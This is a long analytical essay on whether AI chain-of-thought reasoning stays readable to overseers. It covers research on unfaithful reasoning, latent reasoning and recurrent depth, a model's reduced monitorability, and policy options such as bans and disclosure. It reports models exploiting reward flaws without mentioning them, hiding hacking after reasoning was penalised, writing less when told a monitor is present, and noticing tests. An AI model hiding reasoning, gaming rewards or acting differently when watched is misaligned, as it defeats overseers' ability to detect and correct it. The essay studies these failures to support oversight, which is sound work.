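### Whether the text shows the real reasoning

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option and a file label containing the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.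 In these cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

More reinforcement learning on correct answers helped at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder set. Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings with a deliberate flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

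These results are evidence against trusting a chain of thought as an accurate account of a model's reasoning, but they don't show that a model can hide a long and difficult plan. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write anything about it. On a harder task, the model may have to write out more of the relevant reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. One model acts as a monitor and tries to predict something about another model's behaviour. In some evaluations, the researchers make one change, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. In others, they use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask the monitor which solution the model used. The rest concern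 properties that the researchers can verify separately, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, and monitorability rose in the early stages. The weakest result was very low monitorability in a test of whether the chain of thought reveals a model's reasons for flattering the user.

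The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a chain of thought fails Anthropic's test unless it mentions one particular influence, whereas a monitor can infer an answer from partial clues. OpenAI also found that a monitor could infer more if someone asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint. Most of the gain came from the new chain of thought that the question prompted, not from the model's reply.

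Developers can also damage this source of information by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected to any product, that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

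If the 26 percent rise accurately measures the increase in hacking, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 silent. An overseer who counted only hacks with incriminating words would have seen a drop from 89 to 80 and concluded that the model was cheating less.

Correcting the mistake may not remove all of the pressure. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such accidents among several suspected causes of lost monitorability. Another suspected cause is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can also change the written reasoning. At least some of the damage seems reversible, however. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output. It improved monitorability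 in all three test models whose written reasoning had deteriorated.

OpenAI already uses readable reasoning to detect reward hacking, according to Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026). This part of the 2023 case has held up well. People can oversee agents that reason in words better by reading that reasoning than by looking at their actions alone.

### How much a model can do without words

An overseer who reads a model's chain of thought can't see reasoning that the model doesn't write there. Ward and colleagues tried to measure how much reasoning models could do without writing it down. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer. They estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would need for each question, then found the task length at which each model succeeded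 half the time.

For GPT-5.5 that length was about three minutes. It had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, with a 95 percent interval for the doubling time of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, the length will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Another AI model estimated many of the human times, but the trend was similar when the researchers used only questions with measured times. Measuring each question instead by how much text an older reasoning model needed to solve it gave a doubling time of 437 days.

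Ward and colleagues think three minutes of unseen reasoning may be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough for a complicated long-term plan to gain power. Their figure is for how much reasoning a model could do unseen, which can be more than it actually does, since some models write out reasoning they don't need to. It is also a lower bound, because models may be unused to answering so abruptly.

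OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The paper studies two indirect measures of monitorability, both of which it calls imperfect. The first is how well a model performs without written reasoning, which improved as base models got better at predicting text and with some changes of architecture. The second is how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains, which reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase.

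Better prediction of text is the basic aim of pre-training, so developers can't easily give it up to keep their models readable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence linking better prediction to reasoning that is harder to monitor. Habryka's prediction that reasoning inside the network would become dominant has not come true, but the trend is in the direction he predicted.

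It is harder to say whether the optimism of 2023 did any harm. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build agents, and would almost certainly have built them if neither essay had appeared. Harm is more likely to come from relying on agents' readable text to monitor them. Wang and colleagues describe monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *astra is hard to monitor* argues that the company has no promising backup. If confidence in readable text held back work on other methods, the optimism would have backfired. But the company may have relied on the text because nothing else worked as well.

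### Why early evidence reassures too much

An early test can be accurate and still tell people very little about a paradigm's future. Suppose someone thinks a new paradigm has a 50 percent chance of being safe at scale, meaning once its systems are very capable. If it is, it will pass an early test 95 percent of the time. If it isn't, it will still pass 80 percent of the time, because most of its dangers appear only in systems far more capable than the prototype. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The paradigm passes, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that it is safe:

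(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The pass raises the probability that the paradigm is safe from 50 percent to 54 percent. The increase is small because safe paradigms, which pass 95 percent of the time, are only slightly more likely to pass than unsafe ones. A failure would have been more informative, cutting the probability to 20 percent.

If the tests were independent, ten passes would raise the probability to about 85 percent. But early tests tend to be correlated, because they examine similar small systems for similar faults. If an unsafe paradigm that passes the first test is bound to pass the other nine, those nine passes add no evidence, and the probability stays at 54 percent. The 2023 demonstrations that agents have readable plans were correlated in this way. Smallville, AutoGPT and Voyager all put scaffolding around language models that developers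 had not yet trained end to end on long tasks, so none of them could show what such training would do.

Advocates also often choose the tests. Suppose they run three independent tests of the kind above and announce only that the paradigm passed one. An unsafe paradigm will pass at least one of the three 99.2 percent of the time and a safe one almost always, so the announcement should raise belief that the paradigm is safe from 50 percent to only 50.2 percent. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally try the tests they understand and stop looking when the result fits what they expected.

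Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini provide a mild example. They discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 argued for the answer a prompt favoured without mentioning the prompt's influence. The philosophers were not very worried, partly because they tried similar prompts on GPT-4, which neither gave wrong answers nor reasoned badly. They reported this openly, and it may well have been true of GPT-4 on those prompts. But it was an informal check by people with a thesis to defend, and two years later Anthropic tested newer models with a larger set of hints and found much the same fault.

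Even a developer's careful tests can quickly become outdated. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation of leading models as reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily disguise it. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that ordinary training methods can increase that control. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

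### Choosing on weak evidence

Defenders of steering can fairly reply that every paradigm is untested at scale while there is still time to choose it, so a rule against relying on early evidence would exclude all of them, including whichever one companies build by default. The default usually has no better evidence behind it, and refusing to choose leaves the decision to commercial pressure.

The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If two designs cost the same and only one has passed a test, a small rise in the probability of safety is reason enough to prefer it. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between paradigms, where the 2023 argument has held up fairly well, since text that reveals part of an agent's reasoning is still better than no text. But the claim that agents cut the risk of catastrophe to 0.05 percent needed far stronger evidence than anyone had.

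Dropping other precautions also needs stronger evidence. An overseer might relax a safeguard only when the paradigm is at least 95 percent likely to be safe. Starting from 50 percent, the paradigm would have to pass the weak test 18 independent times to reach that threshold. With a test that unsafe paradigms failed 95 percent of the time, one pass would be enough. It is therefore worth trying to find tests that a bad design would probably fail, and letting the design's critics choose some of them.

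Early evidence can be more useful when it measures a trend across increasingly capable models, because a fault that is harmless today may already be growing. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pre-training compute spanned a hundredfold range. It found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more compute to answer each question, a competitive disadvantage that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax" and thinks developers may have to accept when the stakes are high. Ward and colleagues want companies to track how long a task their models can do without written reasoning, which takes few resources to measure. A company could then decide in advance the task length at which it will stop treating the chain of thought as a main safeguard.

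## Keeping AI reasoning in words: acting too early or too late

Written reasoning shows overseers things that a model's actions don't, so many safety researchers want companies to agree to keep it. Committing now would mean giving up designs that nobody has shown to be harmful, but companies that wait for proof may have built their products around those designs by the time it arrives.

### The proposals of 2025

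In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They warned that new architectures could reduce models' need to reason in words.

Later that year, a group of policy researchers considered how to prevent this. If keeping reasoning readable makes models perform worse, no company wants to be the only one to accept that loss. If the loss is small, companies could promise one another to keep reasoning readable. A government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a readable chain of thought, or refuse to buy models without one. If governments feared that such rules would drive development abroad, they would need an international agreement, which the group thought difficult but not impossible.

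The right option therefore depends on how large the competitiveness penalty is, which nobody knew. The group asked an informal sample of technical AI safety researchers to estimate it. The median respondent's central guess was that latent reasoning would make AI about ten times more efficient by the time it matched people at most mental work. One member of the group thought companies would probably abandon written reasoning if the penalty was more than about threefold, so the typical guess implied that an agreement would not last. The answers varied enormously, and the respondents were guessing about systems that nobody had built at scale.

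### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary transformer sends its internal numbers through each layer once and then produces a word. A model with recurrent depth works as follows:

1. The first layers turn the text so far into internal numbers.
2. A block of middle layers transforms those numbers.
3. The result goes back to the start of the same block, which transforms it again. This repeats a set number of times.
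4. The last layers turn the final result into the next word.
5. That word joins the text, and the process starts again.

Some versions loop all the layers, not just a middle block. Either way, the model does more computation per word without needing more weights, so a developer can get better performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

The loops don't let the model carry any more hidden reasoning from one word to the next than an ordinary transformer does. Some more radical designs do, by repeatedly feeding the model's internal numbers forward in place of a word, and they may write nothing until the end.

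Opaque serial depth is a way to compare these designs. A computation is serial when each step has to wait for the one before. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring the longest chain of such steps that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret, such as a written word. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a rough formula for an ordinary transformer:

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

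Width is how many numbers represent each word inside the network, and length is how many words or word fragments the model can process at once. Both logarithms are rounded up.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072. The base-2 logarithms of the width and length are 13 and 17, so each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the depth is 5,160. If the model writes a thousand words of reasoning, the depth stays at 5,160, because every written word restarts the count. If it runs all its layers twice per word, the depth doubles to 10,320, the same as for an ordinary model with 120 layers, and if it runs them ten times, the depth is 51,600. If the model instead reasons for a thousand steps in internal numbers without writing a word, the depth is over five million.

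For comparison, Redwood Research puts every openly available model that reasons in words at 17,000 or less. A model that loops twice is well within that range, but one that loops ten times can far exceed it, so the number of loops matters more than whether a model loops at all. Huginn, a small research model, can run 64 loops, while the largest looped model that researchers had described by mid-2026, with 20 billion parameters, uses two.

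### What changed in Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model used loops. His figure fits a fairly shallow network that loops a few times, but not one that reasons internally for thousands of steps.

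OpenAI's documents describe how Astra behaves, but their account of its training doesn't mention loops. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the standard tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought could infer less about Astra's behavior than about Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When the two models wrote equally long chains, most of the gap closed, but it remained in two test settings. In one of them, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

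Astra could also do much more with its written reasoning switched off. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task the model could manage this way had risen about tenfold. Ward and colleagues measured a doubling roughly once a year, a rate at which a tenfold rise would take more than three years.

Astra was also better at controlling what its chain of thought contained. In one test, telling it that a monitor was present could make it write much less. This control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the models OpenAI tested in March had lost it with more post-training.

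The cause of all this is much less clear. OpenAI is "quite confident" that its architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, but that statement doesn't cover the growth in what the model can do without writing. A few days after the release, Pachocki gave three reasons why OpenAI could rely less on reading its models' reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training makes them more capable without it. He did not list architecture, although OpenAI's November study found that it can matter. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

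The most relevant outside experiment used Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance that can run with different numbers of loops. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave the models a hint containing the answer to a question and told them not to mention it. They scored how well a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had used the hint. When they raised the number of loops from the usual four to eight, the smaller model's score fell from 78 to 42 percent on logic questions, from 41 to 24 percent on science and from 54 to 44 percent on engineering. The scores barely changed on the other five kinds of task.

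Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no sign that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. The models were tiny compared with Astra, and the comparison was rough because the looped and ordinary models were trained differently. Still, the results suggest that extra depth can make a model harder to read, and that looping is no worse in this respect than adding the same depth with more layers.

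OpenAI's documents therefore show that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The claim that it uses recurrent depth comes from press reports, and nobody has publicly shown that the loops caused the decline in monitorability.

### The dispute and the dismissals

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He and other critics worried less about Astra itself than about what would follow. They feared that a company could train a model with few loops and later increase the number, and that rivals would do the same. Some thought no company should give up even a little readability for performance, because the norm of readable reasoning would be hard to restore.

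Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides, including Greenblatt and Pachocki, had signed the 2025 paper. They agreed that readable reasoning was valuable but disagreed about how much a limited amount of looping endangered it.

OpenAI defended Astra by saying that it behaved better even though it was harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This evidence is relevant, but it depends on the model behaving the same way when it isn't being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw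 were not substantial evidence either way. Behavioural tests were becoming harder to interpret while OpenAI was relying on them more.

OpenAI also promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not define the limit.

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said that they had not leaked the story about Astra's architecture and had stayed within the company's norms when dealing with outsiders. They also said the story had undermined their work helping to negotiate limits on unmonitorable architectures across several companies. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, so it can't settle why OpenAI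 dismissed them.

Their main request on this subject was that companies which rely on monitorability for safety should not do anything that reduces it further. This is much broader than a ban on an architecture and, taken literally, could also rule out improvements in ordinary pre-training.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The dispute is an example of a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The information half of the dilemma is that society can change a technology most easily when it is new, but people don't yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. The power half is that by the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

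Collingridge gave an example from the early days of the motor car, when a British royal commission thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. People could see the dust and deal with it, but nobody could have predicted the car's much larger effects on towns and daily life with enough confidence to act on them.

He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, so most of his advice is about keeping decisions reversible. Decision-makers should prefer options whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct. They should keep alternatives available, be wary of projects that commit a lot of money for a long time, and continue looking for evidence that they chose wrongly.

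Later scholars have questioned how sharp the dilemma is. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argue in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) that it rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power that often don't hold. For example, developers usually build a technology for a purpose, so people can know something about its likely effects early on. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek argue in *Ethics from Within* (2019) that a technology can change the values by which people judge it, so waiting doesn't guarantee a neutral verdict. People who get used to AI systems that reason out of sight may stop seeing this as a fault. In a 2018 review of Collingridge's work, Audley Genus and Andy Stirling complain that people keep citing the dilemma but neglect his advice on handling it.

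Liebert and Schmidt's criticism fits latent reasoning particularly well. Nobody can measure the harm from an architecture before it is built, but anyone with the design can calculate its opaque serial depth before training. That gives companies some early information to act on, if this depth is a good enough guide to the danger.

### Restrict now or wait for evidence?

Safety researchers argued about the timing in an online discussion. One thought it would be easier to get a new architecture removed from the next training run once clear evidence showed that it made models harder to monitor. Without such evidence, a safety team would be asking colleagues to give up a real advantage because of a theory.

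Another participant replied that the evidence would probably arrive only after a company had spent heavily on a model that many of its staff had worked hard on and wanted to release. Changing the architecture would mean repeating the whole training run, so the company would be tempted to patch the problem with a bit of extra training instead. The same argument would recur with every new model.

The evidence might also be too weak to settle anything. A new architecture may have little effect at first but make models' ability to reason without writing improve faster with each generation. Suppose ordinary models can reason for three minutes without writing, and this doubles every year. Models with a new design also start at three minutes, but their time doubles every eight months. After eight months they are at six minutes and ordinary models are at just under five, a difference easy to dismiss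 as measurement error. After two years they are at 24 minutes and ordinary models are at 12. A doubling time of eight months is within the margin of error that Ward and colleagues gave for the existing trend. By the time the difference is unmistakable, the company may have built several generations on the new design and be locked into it.

This participant therefore wanted to restrict such architectures as early as possible, while companies had invested little in them and political interest was high. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) supports the same priority on grounds of accountability, arguing that AI should not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

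Astra partly supports each side. The decline in monitorability was large enough to detect before release, so it was not the slow change that advocates of early action fear. But OpenAI still released the model, which supports those advocates' prediction about how companies behave once they have trained one. The cause is still disputed, so even a decline this large hasn't given the other side the clear evidence against an architecture that it was waiting for.

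An early restriction could also target the wrong thing. A ban on looping would stop a 60-layer model from running twice but allow an ordinary 120-layer model with the same opaque depth. A cap on depth would treat both models the same, and it would be easier to reverse because regulators could raise it if deeper models turned out to be readable. But neither rule would address better pre-training, one of the causes OpenAI identified.

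Changing course late may be easier here than it was for cars. A developer that has trained a model to work with different numbers of loops can lower the number as easily as raise it. But customers may by then depend on the extra performance, and a company that lowered the number when its rivals didn't would lose customers to them.

### What the choice depends on

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what matters. Suppose a ban on an architecture costs 1 unit in lost performance. There is a 25 percent chance that the architecture is harmful. If it is, and people discover this in time, switching away late costs 3. If they discover it too late, they are locked in to a harmful design, which costs 10. Let q be the chance that they discover the harm in time. The expected cost of waiting is

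0.25 × (3q + 10(1 − q)) = 0.25 × (10 − 7q)

This is less than 1, the loss from the ban, only if q is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. So even though the architecture is probably harmless, waiting is better only for someone who is quite sure of spotting any harm in time.

The answer changes a lot with the inputs. Each row of this table changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Waiting is better if the chance of timely discovery is |
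|---|---|
| None | above 86% |
| Chance of harm is 10% | anything above zero |
| Chance of harm is 40% | never high enough |
| Ban costs 2 | above 29% |
| Ban costs 0.5 | never high enough |
| Lock-in costs 20 | above 94% |
| Late switch costs 1 | above 67% |
| Late switch costs 6 | never high enough |

If the chance of harm is more than one in three, the ban is better even when people are certain to discover the harm in time, because the expected loss from switching late is already more than 1. Doubling the loss from lock-in makes little difference. The loss from the ban, which the informal survey was meant to estimate, matters much more. It would be very large if the tenfold guess were right, but the gains from looping so far look much smaller. One participant in a discussion of Astra read the research on the 20-billion-parameter model as showing a speed-up of about 30 percent.

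### How a successful restriction could backfire

A restriction could hold for several years and still leave the world worse off. The policy researcher who reported the survey feared that companies would keep reasoning readable for a while, then abandon the agreement and rush to apply all the computing power they had built up in the meantime to the architectures they had avoided. AI could then suddenly become much more capable. This is a version of the overhang argument that Christiano used to defend RLHF.

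Suppose the industry's computing power doubles every year for three years, and latent reasoning makes it ten times as effective. Without a restriction, companies might achieve the tenfold gain gradually, and effective computing power would grow by a factor of about 4.3 each year. With a restriction that collapses at the end of the third year, it would double each year and then jump tenfold, perhaps within months. Effective computing power reaches 80 times its starting level either way, but governments and safety researchers have much less time to react to the tenfold gain if it comes all at once.

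This possibility can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. If a ban has a 30 percent chance of collapsing, and a collapse adds a loss of 5, the ban's expected loss rises from 1 to 2.5. Waiting is then better if there is any chance of discovering the harm in time.

Still, three years of readable models would be useful. Researchers could study them, use them for safety work that requires a lot of trust, and improve methods for reading a model's internal numbers. A restriction that collapsed after those methods were ready would do much less damage. The policy researcher was undecided but thought, on balance, that readable reasoning was worth trying to preserve.

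A restriction could also give false reassurance even if every company followed it. Companies might keep to an approved architecture while better pre-training reduced how much their models needed to write. Regulators would see full compliance, but the text would reveal less every year. One critic in the discussion of Astra called coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique a terrible strategy. That goes too far if the alternative is no monitoring, but the brittleness is a good reason not to treat compliance with an architecture rule as proof of safety.

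A ban on loops in particular might even remove a useful tool for oversight. In some looped models, researchers can decode the numbers after each loop into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. One experimenter who tried this on an Ouro model found that more than 95 percent of the words were the same after every loop, so an overseer could concentrate on the few that changed. If a ban pushed developers toward ordinary networks of the same depth, overseers would lose these intermediate readings and gain nothing. But single words are far less informative than a written chain of reasoning, and overseers can't tell from a changed word why it changed.

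### Disclosure and better ways of reading models

Disclosure rules would let companies choose their own architecture but make it easier for others to find out what they chose. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most advanced models, including internal prototypes. They would also share their evidence on monitorability with outside experts, perhaps every six months, and publish a policy on how they trade off monitorability against performance. The experts could check the depth figures by interviewing employees, and employees could report false claims to the experts, so a company wouldn't have to show anyone its full design.

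In the calculation, disclosure makes timely discovery more likely. If the chance is 50 percent without disclosure, waiting has an expected loss of 1.63. If disclosure adds a loss of 0.1 but raises the chance to 95 percent, the total falls to 0.94, slightly less than the loss from a ban. If it raises the chance only to 80 percent, the total is 1.2, which is better than waiting without disclosure but worse than a ban. The benefit also depends on companies or governments acting on what they learn, and as the Astra case shows, a company can publish a substantial decline and release the model on the same day.

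Opaque serial depth is also an imperfect measure. Redwood Research says that its version gives the openly available model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a misleadingly high score because of long chains of trivial computation. The measure also doesn't account for training that makes the written text unreadable, and it captures only some of the danger when looped models start to communicate in internal numbers. A company with a low score could still have a model that is hard to monitor. draganover therefore wants companies to publish how their base models' skill at predicting text relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. This would help reveal a decline in monitorability that comes from pre-training, which a report on architecture would not show.

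Better interpretability would reduce the need for either kind of rule. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in words with models that reason in a few internal states, and tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had relied on a hint. The monitor's success depended more on the task, and on how much of the model's internals it could see, than on whether the reasoning was in words. This is encouraging for monitoring latent reasoning directly. But spotting reliance on a hint in a maths problem is much easier than following a long plan, and Ferreira and colleagues don't claim their result extends beyond their setup.

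Developers can also try to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar's method for repairing damaged models also helped with undamaged ones, improving monitors' predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The method doesn't restrict architecture, so it would avoid many of the drawbacks of a ban if it worked on the largest models.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, and that no other method could yet fully replace visible reasoning. Companies that give up readable text now would be relying on replacements that researchers are still developing.

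## A funder's benchmark programme: when one actor can decide for all

A research programme can go ahead with one willing funder, while a limit on AI architectures works only if several companies accept it. If the programme speeds up AI, everyone is affected. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, planned to pay for better tests of language-model agents. Ajeya Cotra, who led the plan, expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this. She worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors decides for the rest, so she consulted other specialists before going ahead.

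### The plan and the survey

Specialists disagreed at the time about what agents would soon be able to do. Some expected them to outperform professionals at almost every task within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, couldn't settle this because most tested answers to self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks made of realistic jobs, the hardest of which would take a human expert a few hours or more. A high score on these should worry a sceptic, and a low score should reassure someone who feared an imminent catastrophe.

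The programme aimed to measure agents, not to favour them, so it was not paradigm steering in the strict sense. But anyone who funds or publishes a supposedly safer design faces the same problem of acting alone, and few people have documented their handling of it so fully. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) describes how better tests could speed up AI by revealing commercial uses and attracting investment, or by helping researchers improve their models faster. But Cotra hoped that good measurements would convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would let companies and governments tie precautions to what models could do.

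Cotra sent her survey to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk for several years. She tried to include academics, company researchers, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about alignment. In her email, she told them she expected the programme to shorten the time to superhuman AI, and linked to a page on the risks and benefits and to a four-page description of the projects she might fund. She mainly asked whether the programme would be good or bad overall, leaving aside what else the money and effort could achieve.

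Thirty people replied. Eleven thought the programme would be positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and none chose "negative". Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea at once and 11 feeling torn. The missing replies alone could not have reversed the majority, because 25 of the 47 people would still have been in favour even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed.

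The choice of the 47 people could have mattered more. One reader argued that an independent party should have run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, picked the sample herself and first told people that she wanted to launch the programme. The replies were not anonymous, and anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to agree with her. One respondent, Christiano, is married to Cotra and had already argued publicly for sharing information about what agents can do.

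Cotra had invited respondents to suggest people or schools of thought she had missed, and nobody did. She also argued that if 80 percent of the sample agreed, a critic would have to give dissenters much more weight to reverse the result. That is a good answer to someone who would have picked a slightly different sample of 47, but it doesn't help if nearly everyone in the field shares a mistake.

The published comments show that at least some respondents felt free to express doubts. Nate Soares of MIRI, who answered "no idea", thought tests had a good chance of creating a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test revealed a dangerous ability. He would have preferred hard limits on the current paradigm and early work on alternatives, which is a proposal for paradigm steering. Habryka leaned positive, but his view depended on the kind of project. He thought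 small projects that adjusted existing models for under about $1 million were probably good, but that spending $5 million to train leading models on a large variety of games would be bad. The respondents were judging a description of the programme, so whether it met Habryka's condition would depend on the grants it made.

### Why the most optimistic actor decides

Cotra's worry came from a model in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose any one of N people could start a project, and all of them want only what is best for the world. The project's true value is V\*, which is positive if it does good and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V\*, so each person estimates it as V\* + d, where d is a random error. F(x) is the probability that d is less than x.

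Each person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V\*. The chance that at least one person goes ahead follows in three steps:

1. One person holds back with probability F(−V\*).
2. If the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability F(−V\*)^N.
3. At least one person therefore goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

In this example, the project is harmful, with V\* = −1, and errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person holds back with probability F(1), or about 0.84. The table shows the chance that somebody starts the project and the average value of the group's highest estimate.

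| People able to act | Chance that at least one acts | Average highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.44 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |

With five people, the most optimistic estimate is on average slightly positive, although the project is clearly harmful. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, and each person is as likely to underestimate the project's value as to overestimate it. The group still acts too often because the highest estimate alone decides whether the project goes ahead. If the project were good, with V\* = +1, the same freedom would do no harm, because the chance that all five people wrongly held back would be about one in 10,000.

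Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. When many bidders estimate the value of an oil field, the winner has usually overestimated it and pays too much. Bostrom and colleagues also contrast their result with a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which explains why large groups can make good decisions. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates gets closer to the truth, while the highest estimate gets further above it. A large group can therefore make a good decision by voting but a rash one if any member can act alone.

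The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is a real example. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two to hunt, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Other people's restraint could not make up for Austin's decision, which was impossible to reverse afterwards.

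### Ways to correct for the curse

People can correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. A person's decision to go ahead matters only when nobody else would have gone ahead. In that case, all the others must have made lower estimates, which is a reason for that person to think their own is too high. Careful bidders reason the same way when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

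The more people there are who can each act alone, the more cautious each should be. Suppose the true values of projects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a project is as likely to be harmful as beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with two people, each should act only if their estimate of a project's value is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

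For a harmful project with V\* = −1, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four people acts from about 50 percent to 9 percent. But it also makes the group miss a good project with V\* = +1 about 6 percent of the time, up from less than 0.1 percent.

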